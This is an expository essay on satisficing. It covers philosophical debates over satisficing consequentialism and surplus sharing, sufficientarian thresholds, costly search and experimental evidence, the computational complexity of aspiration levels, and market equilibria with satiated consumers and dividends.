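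Rogers's *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism* (2010) tries to repair the theory. Rogers reads Hurka as excusing people from improving a good situation but not allowing them to make it worse, and so considers a rule that an act must leave the situation at least as good as before. That rule fails because a person can follow it and still block an improvement. In Rogers's example, Smith eats a cookie, although leaving it would have given him the same pleasure and other people more.

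Another amendment, discussed by Bradley, lets an agent do less than the best only when doing the best would require a sacrifice. This leaves Smith no excuse, but it still lets an agent deny others a large benefit to avoid a trivial loss. Rogers therefore required the sacrifice to be "comparatively significant", though he admitted he had no precise way to judge this. His final version also excuses people from improvements too slight to justify the effort, so a man resting on a bench need not walk to the snack stand for a chocolate bar he would only mildly enjoy.

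These amendments answer Bradley's objection, but they limit when "good enough" is enough. When helping takes neither welfare nor effort from the agent, Rogers's view requires the agent to bring about any appreciably better outcome, just as a maximising view would. The threshold gives the agent latitude only when helping would reduce the agent's welfare or take effort. If an agent must choose between (4,6) and (4,0), Rogers's satisficing consequentialism and the Sodom rule both require (4,6).

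### When the cost is small

Helping others usually involves some burden, so a view that requires it only when it involves none may rarely apply. In *When Enough Is Not Enough*, Weber (2025) states such a view as Gratuitous Goodness, on which an act is impermissible if some alternative has a better outcome and is no more burdensome. He then reports a dilemma from Joe Slater about what counts as a burden. If a mild dislike counts, the principle would let a rescuer save two people from a fire and leave a third just because he isn't fond of the third. If mild preferences don't count, someone who gives away her life savings does wrong by choosing a slightly less effective charity that continues her late mother's work.

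Weber's remedy is to compare the extra good with the extra burden. For a more burdensome act *a* with a better outcome than act *b*, he defines the ratio

[goodness(*a*) − goodness(*b*)] / [burden(*a*) − burden(*b*)].

An agent may choose an act if no more burdensome alternative offers extra benefit that reaches a set ratio to its extra burden, and no equally or less burdensome alternative has a better outcome. Agents can therefore be required to take on a small burden for a large benefit, but not for a trivial one. One of Weber's examples involves a literal surplus, a bouquet that he has because of a billing error and has no use for. An elderly neighbour would enjoy it a little, but the weather is bad and Weber's chair is comfortable. He thinks nobody could blame him for staying put.

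Of the six options (10,0), (7,3), (6,8), (4,6), (4,0) and (3,9), the rule permits only (10,0) and (6,8). Let goodness be the sum of the two payoffs, let the burden be whatever the agent gives up from 10, and let the required ratio of added goodness to added burden be 2. Moving from (10,0) to (6,8) adds 4 to the total and costs the agent 4, a ratio of 1, so the agent may keep everything. Moving from (7,3) to (6,8) also adds 4 but costs only 1, a ratio of 4, so the agent may not stop at (7,3). The last three options are impermissible because (6,8) has a higher total than any of them and costs the agent less. The agent may therefore keep its whole surplus or give up 4 units to bring the other agent 8, but it may not give up 3 units to bring the other agent 3, since one more unit would bring 5 more.

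Weber's rule also forbids generosity that the benevolent rule requires. If the only options are (10,0) and (4,1), keeping the 10 gives the higher total, so it is wrong for the agent to give up 6 so that the other gets 1. This follows naturally from utilitarianism, which counts the agent's loss like anyone else's. But many people would call the gift foolish and still think the agent was free to make it.

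Weber also does not believe that any fixed level protects an agent from moral demands. A person stuck on a railway line may not blow up a crowded train to save himself, no matter how far below his aspiration level death would put him. But this case is about killing others, so it does not settle whether a person must ever fall below his own level to help them.

### The all-or-nothing problem

In the six options, keeping everything is permissible but giving a little is not. The philosopher Joe Horton published a puzzle about this pattern in 2017, and Pummer (2019) presents it this way in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*. Two children are in mortal danger. You can do nothing, sacrifice your arms to save one child, or sacrifice your arms to save both. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great, but saving only one seems wrong because saving both requires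 no greater sacrifice. It then seems to follow that someone who isn't going to save both ought to save neither. That can't be right, since it would discourage a person who is willing to save one child from saving anybody.

Horton's solution makes the duty depend on willingness. Someone unwilling to lose his arms may do nothing, but someone willing to lose them for one child must save both or, failing that, save one. Pummer raises two difficulties. First, no sacrifice made for others would go beyond duty, because being willing to make it would make it obligatory. Second, someone who is willing to help but keeps his arms would act wrongly, while someone who never considered helping would not, so kind people would have stricter duties than mean ones.

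Pummer instead denies that, when one option is permissible and another is wrong, someone who won't take the best option ought to choose the permissible one over the wrong one. In his more extreme case, you can do nothing, press a button that saves a hundred children, or press another that saves the same hundred and also prevents a further child from losing a foot. Pressing either button drops you into a pit of burning coals. Pressing the first is wrong, because it lets a child lose a foot for no reason. But it would be absurd to conclude that someone who won't press the second ought to let all hundred die.

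Pummer instead proposes conditional permissions. You ought to save both children or neither, but if you are not going to save both, you may save one or neither. With a third child in danger, you ought to save all three or none, and if you won't save all three, you may save two or none. Pummer notes that when helping requires no sacrifice, you ought to save both children, and if you don't save both, you ought to save one. Doing nothing is therefore permissible only when helping requires a sacrifice. An agent with capped utility loses nothing by giving up its surplus, so it doesn't have this excuse for keeping it.

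Wang (2024), in *Conditional Obligation, Permissibility, and the All or Nothing Problem*, surveys several other replies and tests Pummer's with a case about fingers. You can sacrifice your fingers to relieve a hundred children of severe finger pain, or make the same sacrifice to relieve them and also save another child's life. Wang doubts that relieving only the pain is better than keeping your fingers. If it isn't, Pummer's principle doesn't imply that you may relieve the pain if you aren't going to save the life, yet it still seems that you may. Wang, like Jeff McMahan, allows that saving only some people can be wrong and yet permissible. Pummer finds it hard to see how an act could be both.

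In *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, Daniel Muñoz argues that rightness has more than one dimension. He separates reasons that require an act from reasons that merely justify it, much as Tucker did for an agent's own good. If you would lose your arms whether you saved one child or two, wanting to keep them can justify saving nobody, but not saving only one. Gordon-Solmon (2020) argued similarly in a talk that keeping her arms is the only interest that gives the rescuer a right to refuse, so once she gives them up, she must save both children.

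A few philosophers deny that saving only one child is wrong. *Something Is Okay!* defends going part of the way towards helping others, and presents this as an objection to the idea that people who give to charity must give where it does most good. Horton and Pummer had each argued for that requirement from the rescue case. Pummer thinks it would be incredible if a rescuer had to save the larger number of nearby strangers, but a donor could save a few distant strangers with a sum that would save many. If Horton and Pummer are right, even an agent that is free to keep its surplus must, if it gives any away, give it where it does most good.

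### Who should receive the surplus

Saving two lives is plainly better than saving only one of them. Choices between recipients are less clear, because they differ in how badly off they are and in how much a gift would help them. Suppose an agent can give its surplus to one of three people, and that a welfare level of 10 is enough for a decent life.

| Recipient | Welfare now | Welfare with the surplus | Gain |
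|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Bill | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Carol | 12 | 18 | 6 |

An agent that maximises total welfare gives the surplus to Carol, who gains most from it. An agent that puts the worst off first gives it to Ann. John Rawls's theory of justice gives the worst off this priority, and so do satisficers with sympathy in some models of repeated games. An agent that wants as many people as possible to have enough gives it to Bill, the only person it can lift to 10.

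Sufficientarianism is the view that people should have enough. Volacu describes two claims that Paula Casal identified in it. The positive thesis is that it matters that people live above a certain threshold, free from deprivation. The negative thesis is that certain further distributive requirements, such as equality among people who already have enough, are irrelevant. Some sufficientarians prefer to replace the negative thesis with a weaker claim, which Liam Shields calls the shift thesis. On this view, there are still reasons to benefit people above the threshold, but the weight of those reasons changes at a different rate than it does below, so Carol could still have some claim.

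Sufficientarians disagree about whether Ann or Bill should get the surplus. Harry Frankfurt favoured bringing as many people as possible to the threshold, which means helping Bill. Roger Crisp gave more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, but only below the threshold. On his view, Ann should get the surplus if each unit of welfare counts more than one and a half times as much for her as for Bill, since she gains 2 and he gains 3. If the same weighting applied without a threshold, Ann would also have to be compared with Carol, and would need more than three times Carol's weight.

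If the surplus should go wherever it brings the most people up to the threshold, who gets it depends heavily on where the threshold lies. With a threshold of 4, only Ann can be lifted to it. With a threshold of 13, Bill can no longer reach it, and the surplus goes to Carol, who is the best off but now falls below it. Sufficientarians have proposed quite different levels. Crisp puts the threshold at the highest level at which an impartial spectator would still feel compassion for the person. Yitzhak Benbaji has three thresholds, the highest being the point above which every small benefit is a luxury. Frankfurt sets it at contentment, where a person has no active interest in getting more.

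Frankfurt's threshold is close to the recipient's own aspiration level, so using it awkwardly favours people who want more. If Ann is content with 2 and Carol wants 13, Ann has enough and Carol doesn't, so Carol gets the surplus. Volacu objects that such thresholds fail to treat people as equally important when resources are scarce and some people satisfice while others maximise. He defends a threshold set independently of what each person wants, with priority to the worse off among those below it. An agent following the benevolent rule would then need to know how its neighbours are faring, not just whether they are satisfied.

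If all three people were above 10, the negative thesis would remove one kind of reason for preferring any of them, but it would not entitle the agent to let the surplus spoil. Hurka's view of happiness would allow the agent to let it spoil if all three were content. Weber's Gratuitous Goodness would not, and neither would the Sodom rule if one of the three could use the surplus and the agent lost nothing by giving it up.

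## Does limited computation force satisficing?

An agent can give its surplus to whoever would benefit most only if it can work out who that is and which option would help them. Simon doubted that people could calculate even what is best for themselves, and limited computation is still the usual explanation for satisficing. That explanation combines three claims. The first is that stopping at a good-enough option is the best policy when examining options takes time, effort or money. The second is that an aspiration level is a workable guide when nobody knows the relevant probabilities. The third, and strongest, is that an agent with limited computing power can only satisfice.

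*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) credits the economist Roy Radner with a related distinction between models that add the costs of observation, computation, memory, communication and delay to otherwise standard optimisation and models that depart from optimisation more radically. The claim about costly search belongs with the first group, since the agent still wants as much as it can get.

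### When each look has a cost

Suppose an agent examines options one at a time, pays c for each look and can return to any option it has seen. It knows how payoffs are distributed, but it learns the payoff of a particular option only by looking. The best option it has found so far is worth a. If the next one is worth X, looking at it gains the agent X − a when X is larger than a, and nothing otherwise. The expected gain from one more look is therefore E[max(X − a, 0)]. The agent should continue while this is more than c and stop once it is less. The level at which it makes no difference whether the agent continues is called the reservation level, and it solves

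E[max(X − a, 0)] = c.

If X is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected gain is the integral of (x − a) from a to 1, which is (1 − a)²/2. Setting this equal to c gives

a = 1 − √(2c).

With c = 0.02, the reservation level is 0.8. One option in five is better than that, so the agent examines five on average, which subtracts 0.1 from its payoff. The option it accepts is worth 0.9 on average, leaving a net payoff of 0.8. If the agent always examined 20 options and took the best, that option would be worth about 0.95 on average, but the search would subtract 0.4 and leave only 0.55.

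A maximiser thus stops at an aspiration level when each look reduces its payoff. If an agent with a level of 0.8 finds options worth 0.85 and 0.95 at the same moment, it takes the 0.95, so the philosophical objections to knowingly choosing less don't apply to it. Its level falls to 0.6 if each look reduces the payoff by 0.08, rises to 0.9 if the reduction is 0.005, and approaches 1 as the reduction approaches zero. The agent leaves others only what it hasn't found, and it leaves less as it gets better at searching.

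### How people stop searching

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, tested whether people stop searching once they find an option that meets a reservation level. Students at New York University chose among sums of money, each written in words as an arithmetic problem. Each list had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each option took either three or seven additions and subtractions to work out. The students knew how the values were distributed. In the basic version, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option almost 38 per cent of the time and, on average, earned $3.12 a round less than they could have, a shortfall of 17 per cent.

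| Options in the list | Missed the best, 3 operations | Missed the best, 7 operations | Estimated reservation level, 3 operations | Estimated reservation level, 7 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.8% | 23.6% | $10.05 | $8.41 |
| 20 | 22.0% | 56.1% | $11.73 | $8.39 |
| 40 | 28.8% | 65.4% | $16.38 | $10.39 |

Caplin and colleagues ran a second version with 76 other students to learn why people missed the best option, since a final choice alone doesn't show this. The students could change their selection at any time during two minutes. They received whichever option they had selected at a random moment, and learned which moment only afterwards. This gave them a reason to always select the best option they had found so far, so their changes of selection showed how their search progressed.

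Of the 76 students, 68 behaved consistently with searching the options one at a time and switching only to higher values. A single reservation level for each type of list correctly described whether they stopped or continued in about 86 per cent of cases with the shorter sums and 78 per cent with the longer ones. Stopping at random would have given 50 per cent. A fixed time limit fitted badly, because students who found a high value straight away stopped early. Arithmetic errors during a full search do not seem to explain the results either, because a model of such errors predicted that students would miss the best option in 44 per cent of the hardest lists, but they missed it in 81 per cent.

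The students' levels agree only partly with the theory of costly search. As the theory predicts, they accepted less when the sums were longer and took more effort to check. But the theory's optimal level doesn't depend on the number of options, whereas the students' level for the shorter sums rose from $10.05 with 10 options to $16.38 with 40. If the students cared only about expected earnings, the reservation formula implies that checking an option cost them about 32 cents in the 10-option lists and less than 7 cents in the 40-option lists, although the sums were equally difficult. Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students may have been using a rule of thumb from everyday life, where people look further in a larger set partly to learn what is available.

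An eye-tracking study by Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) reached a similar conclusion about choices under time pressure. People were good at choosing the best of the items they had looked at, and their stopping rule had features of both optimal search and satisficing. Neither study shows any sign that people wanted less than the best. The students in New York were trying to earn more, and the experimenters kept the money they missed.

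### Satisficing without probabilities

The reservation level is easy to calculate only if the agent knows the distribution of payoffs. Simon derived an optimal acceptance price for the house seller in an appendix to his 1955 article. But as Artinger and colleagues point out, he thought a real seller would lack the almost complete knowledge this requires of how likely each future offer is. They also report a regress noted by the economist John Conlisk. If computation uses resources, so does computing how much to compute, and so on without end.

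The economist Charles Manski proposed a model in 2017 that uses no probabilities. The agent knows only that payoffs lie between L and U. It can take an arbitrary option at no cost, pay K to learn which option is best, or pay k to learn whether any option reaches a level it chooses. It can repeat this last step with a new level each time. It aims to minimise its maximum regret, where regret is the difference between the best payoff it could have had and what it ends up with after costs.

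The agent's best first level is the midpoint, (L + U)/2. If some option reaches it, the midpoint becomes the new lower bound, and if none does, it becomes the new upper bound. Either answer halves the range, whereas any other level risks an answer that leaves more than half. Another round is worthwhile as long as it shortens the range by at least k, so the number of rounds is

M* = int[log₂((U − L)/k)],

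where "int" means rounding down to a whole number. With payoffs between 0 and 100 and k = 5, the agent should plan four rounds. These cost 20 and leave a range of 6.25, so its regret can't exceed 26.25. It should pay for the best option outright if K is below 26.25, and otherwise satisfice.

Manski's agent uses aspiration levels to get as much as it can for itself, raising or lowering them after each answer until another round isn't worthwhile. But it then takes the first option in the remaining range, which amounts to bare satisficing among those options. In the example, they differ by at most 6.25 in the agent's own payoff but could differ by any amount in what they leave for others.

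Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin (2017), in *When and how to satisfice*, tested the model on 48 people at the University of York, who each faced 100 problems. Every problem had five hidden payoffs between 1 and 100, generated by a procedure designed to prevent participants from assigning probabilities to them. Participants knew k and K and chose whether to satisfice, optimise or do neither. Those who did neither received the lowest payoff, the outcome Manski's agent guards against.

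Participants' strategy choices agreed with the theory in 2,693 of 4,800 cases, or 56.1 per cent. This is a poor result, because the theory recommended satisficing in 65 per cent of the problems, so a person who always satisficed would have agreed with it more often. Participants skipped deliberation in half of the problems, though the theory recommended this in only 17.5 per cent. When the theory recommended optimising, participants optimised less than 10 per cent of the time. They also tended to plan too few rounds, and matched the recommended number in only 14.5 per cent of the problems where they should have satisficed.

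The theory predicted people's aspiration levels more accurately. It implies that people should weight the lower and upper bounds equally, at 0.5 each, and the estimated weights were 0.44 and 0.55. People therefore seem to have a reasonable sense of where to set an aspiration level even when they misjudge whether to use one.

Participants also earned an average of 31.8 units, more than the 24.3 they would have earned by following the theory. A strategy that protects against the worst case can earn less when the worst case doesn't happen. Hey and colleagues suggest that participants may have been maximising expected utility, or treating the payoffs as evenly distributed. *Explaining Satisficing Through Risk Aversion* (2019) reanalysed the participants' aspiration levels on both assumptions and found a better fit than with Manski's rule, though the participants appeared to like risk rather than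 avoid it.

### Why simple rules can do well

Artinger and colleagues divide research on satisficing into two traditions. The first covers risk, where the agent knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Satisficing usually looks like a mistake there unless searching takes substantial time, effort or money. The second covers problems too large for anyone to solve exactly, as well as uncertainty, where nobody can list everything that might happen. In these cases simple rules sometimes do better than elaborate calculations, even before counting the time and effort the calculations take.

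Their explanation comes from statistics, where the expected squared error of a prediction can be split into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the systematic error of a rule that doesn't match the world. Variance is the error from estimating the rule's settings from a limited sample. A complicated rule can have little bias and still predict badly, because it has many settings to estimate and fits them to chance patterns in the sample. Optimising does best under risk, where there is nothing to estimate and only bias matters. Under uncertainty, a simple rule may do better because its variance is low.

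The review describes a comparison in which investors with ten years of data could either use a sophisticated method to pick a portfolio or divide their money equally among the available assets. None of the sophisticated methods consistently beat equal division. However, in another study, covering 63 datasets, simple rules did well with small samples but lost their advantage as the samples grew.

Much of this evidence concerns simplicity in general. Artinger and colleagues acknowledge that equal division involves neither an aspiration level nor a search. Many of the other tests measure how accurately a rule predicts something, such as whether a customer will buy again. A rule's success at predicting with little information is no reason for someone to turn down a better option they already know about.

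Used-car dealers are a more direct example of agents using an aspiration level. Artinger and Gigerenzer found that nearly all the dealers they studied started with a high price, held it for a fixed period and then lowered it, repeating this until the car sold. They held prices for less time where there were more competing dealers. Two almost identical cars on the same lot can therefore have different prices because one has been there longer. The buyer of the older listing gets a bargain only because nobody paid the higher price, not because the dealer meant to offer one.

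### Why "good enough" can be hard to find

Limited computation would force an agent to satisfice if the agent could find an acceptable option but not the best one. Finding the best option is often infeasible. A salesman planning a round trip through 50 cities has more than 10⁶² possible routes, and no known method is guaranteed to find the shortest one efficiently for every such problem. It is less certain that the agent can find an acceptable option, because setting an aspiration level doesn't necessarily make a problem easier.

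Suppose a carrier's van holds 100 kilograms and customers pay by weight. A maximising carrier wants the heaviest load that fits. A satisficing carrier with aspiration level a has a yes-or-no problem, which is whether any load that fits weighs at least a. Computer scientists call this the decision version of the optimisation problem. If a is 100, the carrier has to find out whether some selection of boxes weighs exactly 100, which is the subset sum problem.

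*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) gives subset sum as an example of a problem whose decision version can be NP-complete. NP contains yes-or-no problems for which one can quickly check a proposed solution, as the carrier can by adding up the weights of a suggested load. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class. Nobody has found an efficient method for any of them, and an efficient method for one would solve them all. Optimisation versions don't have yes-or-no answers, so they are not NP-complete, but they can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything in NP.

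Manski's midpoint rule helps explain why the two versions are so closely related. If payoffs are whole numbers from 1 to 100, an agent can find the highest one by asking at most seven times whether any option reaches a given level. An agent that could answer that question quickly for every level could therefore find the best payoff quickly too. So if optimising is intractable, satisficing must be intractable at some levels.

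Satisficing does make it easier to know when to stop. A carrier that wants a load of at least 90 kilograms can confirm that a load is acceptable by adding up the weights of the items, but it may have to rule out an enormous number of alternatives to confirm that no heavier load would fit.

A low enough aspiration level can also make the search easy. Suppose each box fits in the van alone, but all of them together do not. The carrier loads the boxes from heaviest to lightest and stops at the first one that doesn't fit. That box and the load together exceed the van's limit of 100 kilograms, and the load weighs at least as much as the box because it includes one at least as heavy. The load must therefore weigh more than 50 kilograms. A carrier that aspires to 50 will always succeed this way, while one that aspires to 100 may face a very long search.

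But lowering the payoff level helps only if the payoff is what makes the problem hard. A school may struggle to find any timetable that never puts a teacher in two rooms at once, and lowering its standards for the timetable's quality won't help. Satisfiability, another NP-complete problem, has this form, since the task is to determine whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once.

NP-completeness concerns the worst cases as problems grow, and particular cases may still be easy. If every box weighs a whole number of kilograms, a computer can solve the carrier's problem quickly by recording which totals up to 100 are possible. This record becomes too large to manage when the weights are given very precisely.

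### What a limited agent can do instead

Psychologists often respond to intractability by saying that people use heuristics, or mental shortcuts. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, object that this doesn't rescue a theory in which people solve an intractable problem. A shortcut that was fast and always gave the right answer would show that the problem was tractable after all. If the shortcut sometimes gives a wrong answer, people are not doing what the theory describes. Van Rooij and colleagues recommend changing the theory's account of what people achieve. Wright and van Rooij, in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, reject another common defence, that people only behave as if they performed the calculation, and conclude that even an "as if" theory has to describe something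 tractable.

The same objection applies to a theory that people always find an option that meets a fixed level. Simon's idea of a moving aspiration level is easier to defend. In a passage quoted in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021), he wrote that failing to find a solution would lower the aspiration level and so "bring satisfactory solutions into existence". An agent like this can always finish if it can find any option. But the level at which it stops depends on how hard the search was, so that level is a poor measure of what the agent needs. If a carrier needs 80 kilograms to cover its costs but lowers its aspiration level to 60 and stops there, it has not created a surplus of 20 for anyone else.

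An agent with little computing power can manage without an aspiration level. It can search until its time runs out and take the best option it has found. Or it can follow a simple rule, as a salesman does if he plans a route by always going to the nearest city he hasn't visited. *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (Hansson and Mayer, 2013) observes that shortest-path methods usually take exponential time and that users prefer to get satisfactory answers quickly. Yet it recommends methods that maximise expected utility within the available resources. Limited computation can prevent an agent from being sure which option is best, but an aspiration level is only one way of dealing with that.

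### The cost of following each surplus rule

The minimalistic and benevolent rules both add a second optimisation, since the agent must find the acceptable options and then choose the best of them by a further standard. Artinger and colleagues describe a similar two-stage procedure, studied by Manzini, Mariotti and Tyson, in which an agent satisfices first and then maximises over the remaining options. The second stage takes a few comparisons for a short list, such as the six pairs of payoffs used earlier, but it can be harder than the first when options have many parts.

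Suppose the carrier needs a load of only 50 kilograms and a neighbour can use any space left in the van. The boxes weigh 47, 38, 31, 26, 19 and 12 kilograms.

| Method | Load | Left for the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising rule | 38 + 31 + 19 + 12 = 100 | 0 |
| Bare satisficing rule, heaviest boxes first | 47 + 38 = 85 | 15 |
| Bare satisficing rule, lightest boxes first | 12 + 19 + 26 = 57 | 43 |
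| Minimalistic rule | 38 + 12 = 50 | 50 |

Both versions of the bare satisficing rule are easy to follow, but the minimalistic rule can be hard. It requires the lightest load of at least 50 kilograms, so the carrier has to work out whether any combination of boxes weighs exactly 50, which is the subset sum problem again. Six boxes allow only 64 combinations, but 30 allow more than a billion. Taking only what is needed can be as hard to compute as taking as much as possible, even when finding a sufficient load is easy.

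The benevolent rule can be just as hard. If the neighbours are waiting for particular boxes, the carrier has to find the load of at least 50 kilograms that is worth most to them and still fits in the van. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is also NP-hard. The carrier must also find out how much each neighbour wants each box.

An agent that satisfices because it can't compute any further may therefore be unable to follow either rule exactly. An agent that could compute further but is content with its own payoff can use the remaining capacity on the second stage. If both agents get faster, so that the cost of a look falls from 0.02 to 0.005, the agent that was stopping only because of that cost raises its level from 0.8 to 0.9. An agent that wants only 0.8 keeps its level there, and if it cares about others, it can use the faster search to find options that are better for them.

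### Cheap approximations

Vaniver proposed that his "well-behaved" satisficer consider low-impact options early in its search, and loading the lightest boxes first is a simple way to do this. It isn't exact, since it leaves the neighbour 43 kilograms when 50 was possible. But any excess over the carrier's target is less than the weight of the last box it loads, so the error is small when the boxes are light. Going through complete loads in order of weight would be exact, but with many boxes there would be too many loads to examine.

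The order of search affects people's choices as well. Caplin and colleagues found that 53 per cent of the students in their second experiment tended to search from the top of the screen to the bottom, and these students did worse when the best option was further down. *Search, Choice, and Revealed Preference* (Caplin and Dean, 2010) showed that if a satisficer searches in random order, its choice among options above its reservation level is random too. *Decisions over Sequences* (2022) notes that when the order is fixed, a satisficer's choices from a set can't be distinguished from those of someone maximising a preference. A satisficer that always examines low-impact options first therefore behaves as if it preferred them. Rearranging a list may be enough to make people leave more for others, although these experiments did not test this.

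Searching in order of impact requires the agent to know the impact of an option before examining it. If it doesn't, it can set a second aspiration level, for the other agent's payoff. Suppose each option gives the agent X and somebody else Y, both equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and independent of each other. Each look costs 0.02, and the agent needs 0.8 and has no use for more. There are three simple ways to search:

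- Take the first option with X of at least 0.8. This takes five looks on average and costs 0.1, and the other agent gets 0.5 on average.
- Wait for two such options and choose the one with the higher Y. This takes ten looks and costs 0.2, and the other agent gets about 0.67.
- Take the first option with X of at least 0.8 and Y of at least 0.5. This also takes ten looks and costs 0.2, but the other agent gets 0.75.

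Satisficing on the other agent's behalf is therefore better here than collecting two acceptable options and comparing them, for the same average search cost. The reservation formula also gives the best minimum to set for Y. One option in five is acceptable to the agent, so finding one costs 0.1 on average. If the agent gives the other's payoff the same weight as its own search costs, it should hold out for a Y of at least 1 − √0.2, or about 0.55. If it gives the other's payoff less than a fifth of that weight, it should take the first acceptable option, regardless of the other's payoff. A slight concern for others can decide between options the agent has already found, but it may not justify further search.

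Limited computation can excuse an agent for not finding (6,8). But if the agent has both (4,0) and (4,6) available and knows what each is worth to the other agent, choosing between them takes only one comparison, so limited computation doesn't excuse taking (4,0).

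## Markets and shared channels: proofs about taking only what is needed

An agent that needs 4 units and takes only 4 helps others only if they can get the rest. Economists have worked out when a market gets an unwanted surplus to people who want it, and engineers have proved a related result about radio transmitters that share a channel.

### Why the first welfare theorem assumes that people want more

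In the standard model of a market, everyone starts with an endowment of goods and takes prices as given. A person's income is what her endowment is worth at those prices. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and purchases in which everyone buys a bundle she likes at least as much as any other she can afford, and total purchases of each good equal its supply. The first welfare theorem states that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient.

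The theorem assumes local non-satiation. *On the equivalence between the rejective core and the dividend equilibrium* (Miyazaki and Takekuma, 2010) states the assumption formally: for every consumer, every bundle x and every ε > 0, there is a bundle y with ‖x − y‖ < ε that the consumer prefers to x. Whatever a consumer has, some tiny change would be an improvement for her. She doesn't have to want more of everything, so a person with plenty of bread meets the condition if she would still like a little more firewood.

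The proof needs this assumption because it works by adding up what people spend. If a bundle is just as good as the one a consumer bought, it must cost at least as much. If it were cheaper, she could have afforded a slightly better one and would have bought that instead. A bundle she likes better must cost more than her income. So any allocation that helped somebody and hurt nobody would cost more in total than all the endowments are worth, which is impossible if it only redistributes the same goods. This argument fails if a consumer is satiated, because she may hold an expensive bundle when a cheap one would please her equally, and the difference could pay for somebody else's gain.

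Suppose bread is the only good. A owns 10 loaves and is satiated at 4, so A is equally well off with any number from 4 to 10. B owns nothing and always wants more bread. At any positive price, A can afford all 10 loaves, while B has no income and can't buy any. If A keeps all 10, both have done as well as they can at that price and the market clears. This is a competitive equilibrium, but it is inefficient, because B could have 6 of the loaves without any loss to A.

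Now suppose A follows the minimalistic rule and takes only four loaves. B still can't buy any bread at a positive price, so six loaves go unsold. At a price of zero, B wants more bread than there is. The market had an inefficient equilibrium before, but with A's restraint it has none.

B can't buy the loaves with anything else either, because A wants nothing B could offer. If A wanted firewood and B had some, A would trade bread for it. So an agent with further wants can be more useful to its neighbour in a market than one that is completely content.

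But if the price is 1 and B receives an extra income of 6, B buys six loaves, A takes four, and the market clears efficiently.

### Dividends from unspent income

B's extra income of 6 is what A leaves unspent, since A's endowment is worth 10 and A spends 4. Dreze and Aumann (1986) built an equilibrium concept on this idea in *Values of Markets with Satiation or Fixed Prices*. When satiated traders spend less than they could, the market has a budget excess, which can be divided among the traders as dividends. Each trader's budget is then the value of their endowment plus their dividend. Prices and dividends form a dividend equilibrium if demand equals supply under these budgets.

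A dividend equilibrium isn't necessarily efficient. If the price is 1 and B receives a dividend of only 3, the market clears when A takes seven loaves and B takes three, although A has no use for three of its seven. If A takes only the four it needs, three loaves go unsold at that price, but the price can then fall to 0.5, where B can afford all six remaining loaves. Any positive dividend d is then enough for B to buy all six, because the price can settle at d/6.

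The result is different if A isn't restrained. If B has 6 units of money and A insists on 7 of the 10 loaves, only 3 remain and the price rises to 2. If A insists on all 10, B's demand exceeds the remaining supply at every price. A transfer therefore mostly raises the price of bread unless A is also restrained. If A is restrained but there is no transfer, some bread goes unsold.

Mas-Colell (1992), in *Equilibrium Theory with Possibly Satiated Preferences*, named two situations in which people naturally become satiated. In the first, prices are fixed and people trade ration coupons. In the second, people choose among lotteries for indivisible objects, and nobody can have more than a 100 per cent chance of a favourite. His solution also passes the unspent income of satiated consumers to the others. McLennan (2020), in *Efficient Disposal Equilibria of Pseudomarkets*, generalised it by giving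 each person i a weight αᵢ. If U is the set of people who still want more, person i in U receives the share

αᵢ / Σⱼ∈U αⱼ

of the unspent income.

Suppose C, who also owns nothing and always wants more bread, joins the market. B and C get three loaves each if their weights are equal, but B gets four and C gets two if their weights are 2 and 1. Both divisions are efficient, so efficiency doesn't determine who should receive the surplus. McLennan mentions that a university assigning course places might give larger shares to students with merit scholarships.

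Dreze and Aumann considered their own definition too broad, because every Pareto efficient allocation is supported by some system of prices and dividends. One such allocation gives A two loaves and B eight, but supporting it at a price of 1 requires a dividend of −8 for A, which is a tax that leaves A short of bread. They obtained a narrower answer from the Shapley value, which gives each member of a group the average of what that member adds over all the orders in which the group could assemble. In markets with many individually insignificant traders, every Shapley value allocation has no negative dividends. Each person's dividend depends on the trades open to her, not on how much she wants the goods, so nobody can get a larger dividend simply by claiming to be needier.

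A's indifference also causes a problem if the three people bargain directly. Suppose B and C have three loaves each. A and B could agree that B should have all six, which benefits B and leaves A no worse off. C could then propose the same deal in C's own favour. If A's indifference counts as consent, then whatever the division, some pair can overturn it. This means that the strong core is empty. *Stronger core results with multidimensional prices* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a known problem in economies with satiated agents. If everyone in a deal must gain from it, A never joins one, so A keeping all 10 loaves is also stable.

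Allouch and Le Van (2008), in *Walras and dividends equilibrium with possibly satiated consumers*, object that dividends require a social planner, which is costly and hard to reconcile with a decentralised market. They show that, under certain technical conditions, a market with satiated consumers has a slightly weakened form of equilibrium without dividends. For each consumer, some bundle too large for trade to supply must be as good as the best bundle she could get through trade. A meets this condition, because 11 loaves would be as good as four and only 10 exist. Allouch and Le Van conclude that dividends are relevant only when trade could supply all of a consumer's satiation points, as it could if a fifth loaf made A worse off.

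That conclusion is right about whether an equilibrium exists, but not about whether it is efficient. In the bread market without dividends, A keeps all 10 loaves in equilibrium. If A won't give bread away, a planner may still be the only way to get any to B.

### A market for places

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*, proposed a market that gives everyone an income from the start. It assigns each person to one place, such as a job or a school seat. Everyone receives one unit of artificial money and uses it to buy probabilities of getting the various places. If uᵢⱼ is the value of place j to person i, xᵢⱼ the probability that she buys and pⱼ the price, she maximises

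Σⱼ uᵢⱼxᵢⱼ subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 and Σⱼ pⱼxᵢⱼ ≤ 1.

In equilibrium, the probabilities that people buy for each place also add up to 1. A lottery then assigns the places with those probabilities.

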